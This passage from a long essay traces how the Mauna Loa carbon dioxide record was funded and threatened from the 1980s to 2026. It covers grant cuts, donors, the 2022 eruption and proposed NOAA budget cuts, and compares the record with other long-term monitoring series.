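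NOAA's data were also good enough for the main scientific result. Thoning, Tans and Komhyr (1989), in the second part of *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide at Mauna Loa Observatory*, separated the seasonal cycle from the long-term increase in the first 12 years of measurements and found that carbon dioxide had risen by an average of 1.42 ppm a year. Even if the whole 0.15 ppm difference from Scripps had built up gradually over that period, it would have changed the estimate by only about 1 percent.

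The main danger of closing the Scripps program was that the people, tanks and instruments needed to correct its old data would disperse. The existing measurements would have survived, though NOAA could not have replaced the early ones because its own began 16 years after Keeling's. Scripps revised its calibration repeatedly in the 1980s, and Bacastow and colleagues estimated that up to 0.22 ppm of error might remain in its reference-gas system even after their corrections.

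Closing the whole laboratory in 1981 would also have left NOAA without its regular check on reference gases for about 15 years, until its own manometer was working. NOAA might have built one sooner if it had needed to, and NBS might have worked harder to meet the WMO's requirement. If neither had happened, and the standards had drifted by 0.06 ppm a year, as the Scripps gases once did, the error would have reached 0.9 ppm by 1996. The drift would have changed the estimated yearly rise by only about 4 percent, but the accumulated error would have been large enough to hide or imitate the slow changes scientists were by then trying to find.

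## Short grants, donors and dependence on NOAA since 2005

When Charles David Keeling died in 2005, the Mauna Loa record was famous, but the program behind it still depended on short grants. His son Ralph, who also worked at Scripps, took charge. "I couldn't bring myself to shut it down," he said in an interview for Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025). He already had to support his own record of oxygen in the air, which he had begun in 1989.

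### The loss of half the budget

For some years the carbon dioxide program received about $700,000 a year from NSF and DOE together. NSF stopped paying in about 2010. Keeling cut staff and kept going on about $350,000, according to a November 2013 report in Nature that Scientific American reprinted. That money had to cover the laboratory work in California and 13 stations from Alaska to the South Pole, or about $27,000 per station. By late 2013 he was using spare funds while he waited for DOE to decide on a new application, and he said that "things have never been this dire before."

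The oxygen measurements were also at risk, because NSF had ended its support for them in 2009 and a NOAA grant was about to run out. These measurements help show where carbon dioxide goes, since plants release oxygen as they take up carbon dioxide, while seawater absorbs it without releasing oxygen.

Jim Butler, who directed NOAA's monitoring division, said NOAA could not simply add Charles David Keeling's carbon dioxide stations to its own budget, because the two networks were valuable for being independent of each other. Keeling had used much the same argument in 1981 to save his program from NOAA. NOAA could still have supported an independent group through a grant, but Butler's budget had shrunk by 12 percent since 2011, and his division had stopped monitoring at ten of its own sites.

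Earth Networks, an atmospheric monitoring company that partnered with Scripps, put one of its sensors on Mauna Loa to reduce Scripps's costs. In 2011 the company had announced a worldwide network of 100 greenhouse gas stations, but two years later it was running only 25 and had hardly any customers. Few companies had a reason to pay for such measurements because climate regulation had stalled in Washington.

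In July 2013 Scripps asked the public for donations. The appeal eventually raised about $20,000, enough to run the program for three weeks at its reduced budget. Keeling had described it as "more a fishing expedition than anything", but the money helped pay his staff when funds were short in early 2014.

The appeal came during Barack Obama's second term, so Weart's history is wrong to place this crisis under George W. Bush, who left office in January 2009. Obama favored action on climate change, so an administration hostile to climate research doesn't explain the lost money. The program lost half its budget mainly because it had to compete for grants that agencies had designed for short projects.

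### Why fame did not bring steady money

Morgan and Keeling argue that the record's fame can hinder its funding. Science agencies and charities want to be associated with groundbreaking work, and another year of a famous series continues existing work. Will Happer, a physicist who thinks warnings about global warming are greatly exaggerated, similarly said in an interview that Revkin quotes in *A Vital Challenge* (2026) that members of Congress respond to requests for long records by asking, "Aren't you finished yet?" Despite his views on global warming, Happer favors continuing the measurements indefinitely.

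The results are also free, so an agency that refuses to pay gets the same data as one that does, as long as somebody keeps the program going. As the record becomes more important, each agency has more reason to expect another one to step in. When the graph is complete and up to date, the public has little reason to suspect that the people producing it are short of money.

The work also has few people to defend it. Morgan and Keeling estimate that fewer than 30 researchers make sustained measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Many more scientists use the data, but they have their own projects to fund and can't easily tell an agency to support someone else's laboratory first.

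The program needed private donors because it lacked stable government support, but Keeling said in 2013 that a donor would probably want evidence of such support before committing.

### The Schmidt grants and the Keeling Curve Foundation

That obstacle was less serious than Keeling had feared. In September 2014, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy gave the program $500,000 over five years, according to Scientific American's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation* (2014). The gift came to $100,000 a year, less than a third of what the program had lost since NSF withdrew. NOAA gave the oxygen work roughly $400,000 at about the same time.

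The Scripps group planned to use part of the donation to analyze a backlog of about three years of air samples, measuring the carbon isotopes that help to identify carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Keeling seems to have managed on half the money partly by postponing this work, since air in sealed flasks can be analyzed later, while he kept the continuous measurements running.

Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave the carbon dioxide program another $1 million in 2020, to last through 2025. This came to about $200,000 a year, twice the earlier rate. *Keeling Curve Receives Continuation Funding from Eric and Wendy Schmidt*, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's announcement of the gift, gives a total of $1.45 million, which includes a separate $450,000 for measurements of ocean acidity.

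These grants lasted longer than many federal ones, and nobody seems to have demanded two discoveries a year in return. But the program depended on the continued interest of two donors, much as it had depended on that of Slade and Frieman at DOE. The second grant was due to end in 2025, the year the federal government proposed closing NOAA's research office. The timing was a coincidence, but a program that depends on fixed-term grants will sometimes have to renew one when its other support is also at risk.

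In 2022 Ralph Keeling started the Keeling Curve Foundation to promote long-term environmental measurements around the world. It raises money for public lectures and an annual award to scientists who make valuable but neglected long-term observations, according to Del Mar Sandpiper's *Flatten the Curve*. The profile does not give the amount raised. The lectures and award do not pay for technicians or reference gases. The foundation may make officials and donors more sympathetic to such work, but it was not set up as an endowment for the Mauna Loa record.

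### What NOAA provides besides grants

The program's budget understates the record's cost because NOAA supplies much of what the program needs in kind. By 2025 NOAA was giving Scripps an annual grant, and its staff also took air samples for Scripps, maintained buildings at remote sites and ran the Mauna Loa observatory.

Much of this help comes from an office in the town of Hilo, about 50 kilometers from the observatory. Its eight employees operate much of the equipment remotely. They also travel up the mountains to fill glass flasks with air, which they ship to the mainland for analysis. In August 2025 the office's rent was $164,391 a year, as Brestovansky reported in *CONGRESS WATCH* (2025). That is almost half of the Scripps carbon dioxide program's entire 2013 budget. If the eight employees were paid even $50,000 each, a low guess, their pay alone would exceed that budget.

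Scripps would not have to replace all of this if NOAA withdrew, because only a few of the observatory's roughly 90 measurement programs measure carbon dioxide. But a road, a power line and a building cost nearly as much to maintain for one analyzer as for dozens of instruments.

Losing this help would also be a different kind of emergency from losing a grant. When NSF stopped paying, Keeling could lay off staff and let flasks pile up, but losing power or access to the site would stop both the Scripps and NOAA analyzers.

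### The eruption of November 2022

Mauna Loa began to erupt on November 27, 2022. The next day lava crossed the only road to the observatory. It buried about 6,000 feet of the road, in most places 30 to 35 feet deep, and destroyed the power line beside it. Nobody was at the station. Measurements stopped on November 29, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

Scripps had its own analyzer, reference gases and grants, but these could not keep its measurements going. Having two programs on Mauna Loa protects the record well against a faulty instrument and fairly well against one sponsor withdrawing support, but it did not help here because both programs used the same site.

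About ten days after the eruption, NOAA staff and the University of Hawaiʻi installed two carbon dioxide analyzers in a university telescope building on Mauna Kea, a nearby dormant volcano, to stand in for the NOAA and Scripps instruments. In 1964 the program had gone at least three months without usable data, but this time NOAA had staff in Hilo and a university partner with a powered building on another high mountain. The small Scripps group in California would have struggled to set up the replacement site alone.

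Air on one mountain may differ slightly from air on another, so a new site can shift the level of the record. NOAA agreed with the university to take measurements at Mauna Kea for a year, after which scientists would judge whether the data were comparable. Meanwhile, a helicopter carried solar panels and batteries to Mauna Loa, and the Scripps measurements there resumed on March 9, 2023 (Big Island Video News, 2023), after a 100-day interruption.

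If the Mauna Kea analyzers ran for the planned year, they overlapped with the restarted Scripps analyzer for about nine months. If the monthly difference between the mountains varied by 0.2 ppm, with a correlation of 0.5 from one month to the next, nine months of overlap would determine the average difference to within about 0.12 ppm. An error of that size, confined to three months of a 65-year record, would have no noticeable effect on the long-term trend. A permanent move to Mauna Kea would have required more care, because any error in joining the two series would have affected every later value.

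Restoring the station took much longer than restoring the carbon dioxide measurements. Staff visited once a week by helicopter for the first year, and by its end about a third of the observatory's measurements were running again, according to NOAA's *One year after the eruption, Mauna Loa Observatory has resumed key science activities* (2023). Big Island Video News's *Mauna Loa access road restoration planned after 2022 lava flow* (2024) reported that in September 2024 officials expected to finish repairing the road by April 2025. Crews completed a temporary road on March 26, 2026, almost a year late. Until then, the observatory depended even more than usual on the staff in Hilo.

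### The Hilo lease and the 2026 budget request

In March 2025 the Hilo office appeared on a list of more than 20 NOAA offices whose leases the Trump administration proposed to end. Dickie's *Trump cuts target world-leading greenhouse gas observatory in Hawaii* (2025) reports that the list came from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group led by the businessman Elon Musk, which estimated the saving at $150,692 a year. Ralph Keeling said of the proposal, "You need a Hilo office." Axios' *DOGE moves to cancel NOAA leases on key weather buildings* (2025) quotes a White House official as saying that at NOAA the administration was "simply reevaluating the lease terms, not closing any building".

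The lease was due to expire on August 31, 2025. Three days earlier, Senator Mazie Hirono and two representatives from Hawaiʻi introduced a resolution supporting the observatory and its local offices. It is unclear whether NOAA renewed the lease, renegotiated it or moved the staff, but measurements on the mountain continued after that date.

The administration's budget request for 2026 was a much larger threat because it proposed eliminating the Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, NOAA's main research arm. This office includes the Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, which runs the Mauna Loa observatory and NOAA's worldwide carbon dioxide network. Eos reported that the request contained the line "Total, Climate Research: $0". Sen. Cantwell's office (2025), which opposed the plan, listed the laboratory and its sites at Mauna Loa and Hilo among the programs that would close.

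The administration said it wanted a "leaner NOAA" that focused on core operations and ended "activities that do not warrant a [f]ederal role", according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Some research would move to the National Weather Service and the National Ocean Service, where it would relate more directly to NOAA's mission. Kim Doster, NOAA's communications director, defended the request as providing "ample resources", in a statement quoted in Axios' *New NOAA document spells out further deep Trump cuts* (2025).

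This reasoning resembles the rule under which Charles David Keeling lost the Weather Bureau's support in 1963. A government can reasonably decide that its weather agency should put warnings and forecasts first, but that does not settle who should measure carbon dioxide. The administration did not propose to move the whole monitoring network to another agency. If it believed the federal government should not do this work, it would have needed to explain which state, company or charity could run stations from Alaska to the South Pole.

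Ralph Keeling's main scientific objection was that nobody else could readily take over. Satellites also measure carbon dioxide, but he said scientists have to check them against ground measurements to get reliable long-term trends. He told the news agency AFP that other countries had built their own programs assuming that Scripps and NOAA would keep measuring (Outlook Business, *Climate Watchers Fret Over Trump's Cut to Sciences*, 2025). Morgan and Keeling add that most foreign programs cover particular regions, and that only Scripps and NOAA have prepared the reference gases for the whole field.

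Tim Lueker, who had spent his career in the Scripps program, went further and said the administration "is not making these cuts to save money". There is some support for his claim in the case of the Hilo lease, where the proposed saving was less than 0.003 percent of NOAA's budget, too little to justify risking the observatory. But closing the research office would have saved several hundred million dollars a year, so the size of the savings alone can't show that the administration's concern about spending was insincere.

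Congress rejected most of the plan. P.L. 119-74, passed in January 2026, kept NOAA's funding almost unchanged at $6.17 billion, according to *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026). Lawmakers agreed to move most of the research office's weather programs to the Weather Service but refused to end the office's climate and ocean research. The office's funding fell by nearly 10 percent from the previous year's estimate, probably in part because of the transfer. The law provided about $104 million for climate laboratories and their university partners.

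In May 2025 the Scripps scientists Morgan and Keeling had called the situation the program's "most dire threat ever" and written that the plan, if it succeeded, would probably end their ability to keep the record up to date. Keeling had used similar language in 2013. Such warnings may sound less convincing each time the record survives, although legislators might not have acted without them. The events of 1964 suggest that officials respond more readily to a gap in the record than to a warning, but in 2026 Congress acted before the budget had caused a gap.

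### Money that Congress approved and the laboratory did not receive

Funding remained uncertain under the new law because the executive branch decides when to release the money. More than half of the scientists at the Global Monitoring Laboratory work for a research institute at the University of Colorado, and federal grants pay their salaries. The institute's director, Waleed Abdalati, told Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) that the government paused those grants on February 27, 2026, a month after the law passed.

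The institute's money ran out on March 24. On April 1 it warned 42 employees that they would go on unpaid leave in May unless the grants arrived. The White House's Office of Management and Budget was holding $4.28 million that the government had already approved, according to CU Boulder's *University statement on NOAA GML funding* (2026). Abdalati said the institute had been told the grants were unlikely to be released until the administration explained how it planned to spend NOAA's appropriation. The budget office then released the money, and the institute withdrew the notices on April 16.

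When federal money arrived late in the past, the university paid the laboratory's staff and waited for reimbursement, because it trusted "that the government was good for it", as Abdalati told Stephenson (2026). This time it considered the risk too great, so a delay of a few weeks was enough to threaten half the staff.

The budget office also released the year's money in stages. OpenOMB's *Operations, Research, and Facilities* (2026), a copy of the office's spending schedule, shows that NOAA could use $78.1 million of the money for climate laboratories immediately but had to wait until July 1 for the other $26 million. Spreading out payments can prevent an agency from spending its budget too early, but it makes planning harder for a laboratory that must pay the same technicians every month, especially when the first installment also arrives late.

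Smaller administrative decisions and staff losses, neither visible in the annual budget vote, also caused trouble. In early 2025 the government froze agency employees' credit cards for 30 days. One scientist told Dickie that this hindered the monitoring network, which constantly ships flasks and equipment around the world. NOAA's workforce fell from more than 12,200 full-time positions in 2024 to just over 11,000 in 2026.

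### The 2027 budget and the state of the observatory

In its 2027 budget request, the administration asked for $4.54 billion for NOAA and again proposed eliminating the research office. This time it said the change would "streamline program management", bring research closer to operations and focus NOAA on public safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026).

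The House Science Committee (2026) put the cut at $1.1 billion, while McKenzie, writing for the American Institute of Physics, put it at $1.6 billion. The figures probably differ because Congress had paid for $507 million of NOAA's 2026 budget with leftover money from an earlier infrastructure law. If that money counts as part of the 2026 total, the cut is $1.6 billion, or 26 percent.

NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, defended the request at a House hearing on April 28, 2026. He said that much of the agency's internal research would move to its operational offices and that "it's really the extramural research that's going to be cut", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* (2026). Extramural research is work that NOAA pays outside institutions to do.

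That distinction does little to protect the carbon dioxide measurements. More than half of the monitoring laboratory's scientists are university employees, though they make NOAA's own measurements. The Congressional Research Service lists both laboratories and their university partners among the programs that would lose their funding, and Inside Climate News reports that these include Mauna Loa.

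Lawmakers from both parties objected at the hearing, though some Republicans welcomed the proposed increases for the Weather Service. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, worried about cuts to research on flash-flood warnings after floods had killed 135 people in Texas the previous July. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, argued that protecting lives requires both research and daily operations. The carbon dioxide measurements benefited from sharing a budget with storm research, whose supporters might not have defended climate monitoring by itself.

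By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a budget for 2027, but committees in both chambers had rejected the administration's plan:

- The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would keep the research office, with 2 percent less money than in 2026. Its report would direct NOAA not to close or merge the office's laboratories.
- The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft on November 12. It would give NOAA $6.2 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Gerard (2026), in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*, notes that it also keeps the research office and leaves funding for most of its programs flat or slightly higher.

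In the meantime, a temporary law was keeping agencies open at existing funding levels. Congress passed it on September 1 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and it was due to expire on December 11. Legislators expected to pass another extension lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). An extension would avoid the proposed cuts for a few more months but would not give the laboratory a budget for the year.

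The observatory was recovering in May 2026, with 62 of its 91 daily measurement programs active, according to Big Island Video News' *Mauna Loa Observatory road restored 3 years after lava flow* (2026). These included the separate carbon dioxide measurements of NOAA and Scripps. The station still ran on solar panels and batteries, and the NOAA Global Monitoring Laboratory had no date for restoring utility power.

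NOAA was also planning to redevelop the site, starting with the Keeling Building and later adding a 40-meter sampling tower, new laboratories and better backup power. It announced these plans three weeks after Jacobs had defended a budget that would end the observatory's funding. The agency could do both because its staff have to plan around the money Congress has provided, while the administrator has to defend what the president wants. The new tower will still be of little use without money to operate it.

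### Why cuts to several agencies at once are worse

Charles David Keeling got the record through several funding crises by moving between sponsors. NSF paid for a technician in 1964 when the Weather Bureau would not, and DOE took over much of the cost in 1981 as NSF withdrew. Each time, the new sponsor had money and its own reasons to spend it.

Ralph Keeling doubted in 2025 that this would work again. In 1963, he said, NSF "was sitting there to help", but now the administration wanted to cut NSF, NASA and NOAA together. *Science Funding for FY26 Secured* (bwebster, 2026), published by the American Geophysical Union, shows how broad the proposed cuts were.

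| | 2025 | Requested for 2026 | Approved for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $9.06 billion | $3.90 billion (−57%) | $8.75 billion (−3%) |
| NASA Earth science | $2.20 billion | $1.03 billion (−53%) | $2.15 billion (−2%) |
| NOAA | $6.18 billion | $4.52 billion (−27%) | $6.17 billion (about the same) |
| DOE Office of Science | $8.24 billion | $7.09 billion (−14%) | $8.40 billion (+2%) |

Having several possible sponsors helps a program only to the extent that they can make different decisions. Suppose a program can apply to three agencies, each with a one-in-three chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse is less than 4 percent if they decide independently, but one in three if a single White House decision determines all three answers.

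Even an agency that escaped the worst cuts would be harder to get money from, because scientists who had lost funding elsewhere would also apply to it, and its managers would probably protect their existing commitments first. NSF was not an obvious alternative funder for long-term records either. In June 2026 it was removing ocean-monitoring instruments off Alaska (Dobbyn, 2026, *Alaskans Reel From the Loss of National Science Foundation Ocean-Monitoring Instruments*).

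A donor or a foreign government could cover the few hundred thousand dollars a year that the Scripps group has needed, as the Schmidts partly did. But a new sponsor would also have to support the observatory, its staff and the global network that gives the record much of its value, at far greater cost. The Schmidts' second gift came to about $200,000 a year, while Congress gave NOAA's climate laboratories and their partners about 500 times as much for 2026.

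## Why this record survived when others did not

By 2026 the Scripps program had survived at least seven threats to its funding. People who know its history tend to credit Charles David Keeling. Sundquist and Keeling write that the record would not have been possible without "the remarkable work of one man". But the measurements were also cheap, Keeling had well-placed allies and could apply to more than one agency, and other scientists needed his reference gases. The record also kept producing findings and eventually became famous.

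One surviving record can't show which of these factors mattered. Suppose 100 records each face seven crises, with a two-in-three chance of surviving each. About six will survive all seven by luck, and a historian who studied only those six would probably find a determined scientist behind every one. It is more useful to compare the crises with one another, and then Mauna Loa with records that ended or nearly did.

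### What ended each crisis

| Crisis | What did the most | What else helped | What the evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958: IGY money runs out | Allies (Suess and Revelle) | Low cost | Whether the NSF grant would have come in time anyway |
| 1963–64: Weather Bureau cuts | A second funder (NSF) | Low cost | Whether Keeling's pleas or the gap itself persuaded NSF |
| 1973: NSF cuts the staff | Other funders (NOAA for the observatory, the UN for some of the research) | Findings, since NSF still paid for specific projects | How much the reference gases counted |
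| January 1981: NSF withdraws | Allies (Nierenberg, Frieman and Slade) | A new main funder (DOE), low cost | How much the reference gases counted |
| 1981–82: DOE plans to stop | Allies in Congress | Low cost, a grant from the power industry | Whether the hearing saved Keeling's share or only DOE's budget line |
| 2010–14: half the budget goes | Fame, probably | Low cost, Ralph Keeling's persistence | Why the Schmidts chose this program |
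| 2025–26: proposed end of NOAA research | Allies in Congress | A budget shared with storm research | Whether the record's fame changed any votes |

No row of the table lists Keeling's persistence first. It may have been necessary every time, but it hardly varied, so it can't explain why his appeals failed in 1963 and succeeded in 1964.

The South Pole is a better comparison because Keeling was also responsible for the analyzer there. Both stations used the same reference gases, and in 1960 the South Pole had supplied the better evidence of a rise in carbon dioxide. Yet the Antarctic analyzer shut down at the end of 1963, while the one on Mauna Loa was running again by May 1964. Weart calls the Antarctic work expensive and time-consuming in his AIP history. One technician's pay was enough to restart the measurements on Mauna Loa, so that record probably survived because it cost less.

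University support also helped Keeling persist. Weart points out that the university provided salaries and facilities that scientists took for granted and seldom mentioned in their papers. A researcher whose pay depended entirely on the carbon dioxide grants might have had to find other work in 1964 or 1973.

Allies appear most often in the table, but the explanation is partly circular, since anyone who rescues a program looks like a well-placed ally afterward. What happened after the program lost allies is stronger evidence. Wexler died in 1962, and the analyzer stopped less than two years later. DOE's new leadership removed Slade and Frieman in 1981, and Keeling's support there was soon in doubt. But the government was also cutting budgets both times, so the loss of an ally may have mattered less than it seems.

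The Scripps reference gases clearly helped the program in the mid-1980s, when the standards bureau could not yet replace them. They can't explain the early rescues, because the WMO adopted them only in 1976, or how the program survived for three decades after NOAA took over the world scale in 1995.

New findings do not explain the timing of the rescues well. The program survived both crises of the early 1980s during the two decades between the El Niño result and the next major findings that needed a long record. By then the old result had become more important, as more people worried about global warming.

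Fame came too late to explain most of the rescues. The curve was getting serious attention by the early 1970s, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography, but NSF still cut Keeling's staff in 1973. Fame may, however, protect one station from cuts within a network. *Iconic CO2 Time Series at Risk*, by Houweling, Badawy and colleagues, reported in about 2012 that budget cuts had removed a dozen of NOAA's flask-sampling sites and some of its aircraft sites. NOAA had about 100 such sites and kept measuring at Mauna Loa. The lost sites used the same reference gases as Mauna Loa, but few people outside the field would have recognized their names. Fame is not the only possible reason Mauna Loa was kept, because NOAA also had more invested in a staffed observatory than in a place where someone filled a flask once a week.

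### The Scandinavian network

Four other records help test these explanations. The first began after a 1954 conference in Stockholm, where scientists discussed how the air carries gases that crops need. They wanted regular measurements and gave priority to carbon dioxide, partly because it might affect the climate. Educational institutions paid for 15 stations across Scandinavia.

The readings ranged from about 150 to 450 ppm. Some of the variation was real, because a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep can change the air nearby, but most of it was measurement error. In work published posthumously in 1959, the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby wrote that getting reliable estimates this way was "almost hopeless". The scientists dropped the network in about 1960.

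Ending this record was the right decision, and it did not take a hostile official. Suppose that averaging all the stations had reduced the random noise in each monthly value to 10 ppm. By the formula of Weatherhead and colleagues, detecting a rise of 0.7 ppm a year would then have taken 13 years if the noise was uncorrelated from month to month, and 27 years if the correlation was 0.8, compared with about 4 years at Mauna Loa. Even the 13- and 27-year estimates assume that any bias in the chemical method stayed constant.

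Little of value was lost when the series ended, because Swedish scientists kept studying the question with a better instrument, Walter Bischof's infrared analyzer. More persistence or better allies would only have prolonged the series, and scientists still could not have used it to answer the question.

### The Continuous Plankton Recorder

The British marine biologist Alister Hardy began the Continuous Plankton Recorder survey in 1931. Merchant ships tow a metal box on their ordinary routes. Seawater flows through the box, and a slowly moving band of silk traps the plankton, which analysts later identify and count under a microscope. The ships' help makes the survey cheap for the area it covers, much as the Weather Bureau lowered the cost of Keeling's measurements by hosting them.

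In the late 1980s Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, the survey's main sponsor, decided to close it. The council funded research, and many officials regarded monitoring as weak science, an objection NSF had also made to Keeling's work. A charity named after Hardy took over the survey in about 1990, with money from several countries.

The plankton and fish of the North Sea changed abruptly in about 1988. A survey that closed then would have recorded the start of the change but not whether it lasted. In 2002 Grégory Beaugrand and colleagues used the longer record to show that warm-water plankton in the northeast Atlantic had moved about 10 degrees of latitude north since the 1960s.

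This history supports the case for having several funders. The survey had depended mainly on one council, and rescuing it largely meant finding other funders. It had no equivalent of Keeling's control over reference gases, but it had a staff who had learned to identify hundreds of kinds of plankton the same way year after year, which was harder to replace.

### Ozone at Halley

British scientists at Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast, had measured ozone overhead since the Geophysical Year. For most of that time the series showed nothing alarming, and research managers questioned whether it was worth continuing, though this account comes mainly from the scientists who did the work. The measurements continued, and in 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone had fallen by about a third.

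A NASA satellite had measured the same decline, but its software flagged very low values as probable errors. NASA had kept the original data and soon confirmed the hole, so someone would probably have found it within a few years even if Britain had closed the series in 1980. The measurements at Halley saved time, which mattered because governments agreed in 1987, only two years after the paper, to limit the chemicals responsible.

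Halley is strong evidence that a record can survive without producing a steady flow of findings. It had no famous graph before 1985, but it was cheap, and the institution that ran it was going to keep people at the station for other reasons. Mauna Loa had a similar advantage while the Weather Bureau was paying for the observatory.

### NSF's ocean sensors

The Ocean Observatories Initiative is an NSF network of about 900 buoys and sensors off the American coasts and Greenland. Kaufman (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Backtracks On Removing Ocean Sensors* that it cost $386 million, which would pay for the Scripps program for more than 1,900 years at the annual cost Weart gives. Scientific American's *Trump administration reverses course on plan to dismantle ocean monitoring network* gives $368 million, so one of the two figures probably has two digits swapped.

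Eos' *Trump Administration to Remove Hundreds of Deep Ocean Observation Instruments* notes that the administration had already tried to reduce the network through its budget requests, but Congress had not agreed. In September 2025 NSF paused most of the moorings in the Endurance Array, off Oregon and Washington. Local fishermen complained when the data stopped, according to Ocean Observatories Initiative's *Endurance Array Update*.

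NSF went further in May 2026 with a plan to remove four of the network's five arrays over about 15 months. It told the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which manages the network, on May 8 and announced the plan on May 21. Edson (2026) told users in *NSF OOI Descoping Update for the Community* that the data center and the fifth array, which is connected to shore by cable, would continue operating until September 30, 2028.

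NSF said it wanted a "nimbler approach" that would leave room for new priorities and technologies. Ed Dever, the oceanographer who leads the Endurance Array, said he did not know why the agency had ordered the removal: "We weren't given a really great explanation" (Ryan 2026, *Northwest's yanked ocean observatories start to return to sea*).

NSF reversed its plan to remove the network within four weeks. On June 9 the presidents of the National Academies (2026), which advise the US government on science, issued a statement on the network's importance. Eleven senators from both parties wrote on June 15 that removing it would endanger coastal communities, and two days later the Senate passed a bill to block the plan. On June 18 NSF announced in its *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative* that it would remove no more equipment. The arrays off Alaska, Greenland and North Carolina, where crews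 had not yet removed anything, stayed in the water. Off Oregon, crews had lifted out a buoy and its 7,000-pound anchor as recently as June 16.

Redeploying the Endurance Array is slower, because the moorings need space on specialized ships. Two underwater gliders were at sea again by the end of July. The Ocean Observatories Initiative's *NSF Advances Endurance Array Redeployment* (2026) lists several moorings for deployment in October, so that they would be in place for a developing El Niño, and the rest for spring 2027. The gap of a year or more in the data is permanent. "We'll never know what the story was in between there," Dever said.

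This network had the advantage that people used its data every day, although it was neither cheap nor old and was not identified with a single scientist. Crabbers check the buoys for dangerous waves before they go out, and the Quinault Indian Nation wanted to know where low oxygen might make fishing pointless. These users noticed within days or weeks when the data stopped, and they had senators they could appeal to. Very few people would change their plans if Mauna Loa's daily carbon dioxide figure did not appear.

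These comparisons suggest that a second source of money matters more than the usual history implies, and that persistence and a flow of findings matter less. The second source can be another agency, a group of foreign governments or an institution that keeps the station open for its own purposes. But the four records are a biased sample, because three are still running and all four were prominent enough for people to write about. The aerosol measurements that Robert Charlson lost to NSF's rule are probably more typical.

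### What $200,000 a year bought

Weart's figure of barely $200,000 a year comes to $12 million over 60 years. Published estimates of the value of climate observations are far larger. In *Value of information for climate observing systems* (2014), Roger Cooke, Bruce Wielicki and colleagues calculated that a proposed set of more accurate climate satellites would be worth $2 trillion to $30 trillion to the world.

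The method values measurements by how much sooner they let governments act. It assumes that governments let emissions grow as usual until the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that some variable such as the rate of warming has crossed a threshold, and then switch to lower emissions. More accurate instruments provide that confidence earlier, and their value is the climate damage that the earlier switch avoids, discounted to the present. The result depends heavily on the threshold, the discount rate and the model that converts emissions into damage.

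The 60-year cost of the Scripps program is 0.0006 percent of the lowest of these estimates. Even 60 years of funding at the $104 million Congress gave NOAA's climate laboratories and their partners for 2026 would be about 0.3 percent. These comparisons ignore inflation, but correcting for it would not change the order of magnitude.

The estimate doesn't apply directly to Mauna Loa, however, because it concerns different instruments and assumes that governments act when the evidence reaches a certain standard. They did so for ozone. Four years of measurements had made the rise in carbon dioxide clear by 1962, but no government cut its emissions in response. This method gives no value to an earlier warning that nobody acts on. NOAA's parallel measurements have also reduced the value of the Scripps program since 1974, because most of the information would have existed without the program.

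A more modest calculation avoids most of these problems. At $200,000 a year, the program pays for itself if it has at least a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of preventing a $1 billion mistake. Nobody can measure that chance directly, but governments make climate and energy decisions involving far more money than that, and having two independent records makes a serious measurement error less likely. The case for the program is therefore good without a figure in the trillions.

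### Why the value did not bring in money

The delay before the benefits arrive explains less than one might expect. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a benefit that comes after 30 years is worth 41 percent of its full value today, and at 7 percent it is worth 13 percent. If the record's value before discounting were 100 times its cost, it would still look like a bargain at either rate. Delay matters more to the official who decides on funding, who will probably have left the job before the record produces any new findings.

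The benefits are also spread across every country. If the record is worth $2 million a year to the world, ten times its cost, an equal share for each of about 190 countries is about $10,000. No country would pay the full $200,000 for a $10,000 benefit. An international body could collect the shares, but Houweling and colleagues point out that the WMO offers guidance and sets precision requirements without providing funds.

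Agencies within one country can fail to pay even when the record is worth far more than its cost to each of them. Game theorists call this situation a volunteer's dilemma. Everyone benefits if at least one agency pays, but each would prefer it to be another. Suppose there are n agencies, the benefit to each is b, the cost is c, and they decide without consulting one another. In the standard solution, each refuses with a probability q such that

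q^(n − 1) = c / b

because at that point paying and waiting are equally attractive. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the chance that nobody pays is 1 percent with two agencies and nearly 5 percent with four. Adding possible sponsors makes a gap more likely, because each has more reason to expect that another will step in.

Although each agency could hope that another would fund the record, having several possible funders helped save it because Keeling went from one to the next instead of waiting for them to decide separately. An agency that knew the others had refused could no longer assume that someone else would pay. His persistence and the number of possible sponsors would each have been much less useful alone. This also helps explain why the lead-agency plan was so dangerous, since with NOAA in charge, another agency's refusal would have put no pressure on NSF or DOE.

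Nobody's formal responsibilities covered carbon dioxide, either. When a NOAA unit rescued the observatory in 1973, the money came from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification", under the agency's responsibility for air quality. Weart writes that carbon dioxide went into this budget for lack of a better place. The unit's administrative structure went back to a group that the Weather Bureau had set up in 1948 to track fallout from atomic bomb tests.

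In the 1950s, a few leading scientists and officials knew one another and could give money to people they trusted, which is how Suess and Revelle kept the work going in 1958. As research grew, agencies replaced these personal decisions with formal reviews and defined programs. Weart thinks the growth made this change largely unavoidable. The new system gave outsiders a fairer chance at grants, but it made a project that fell between two programs harder to fund.

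### When a series should end

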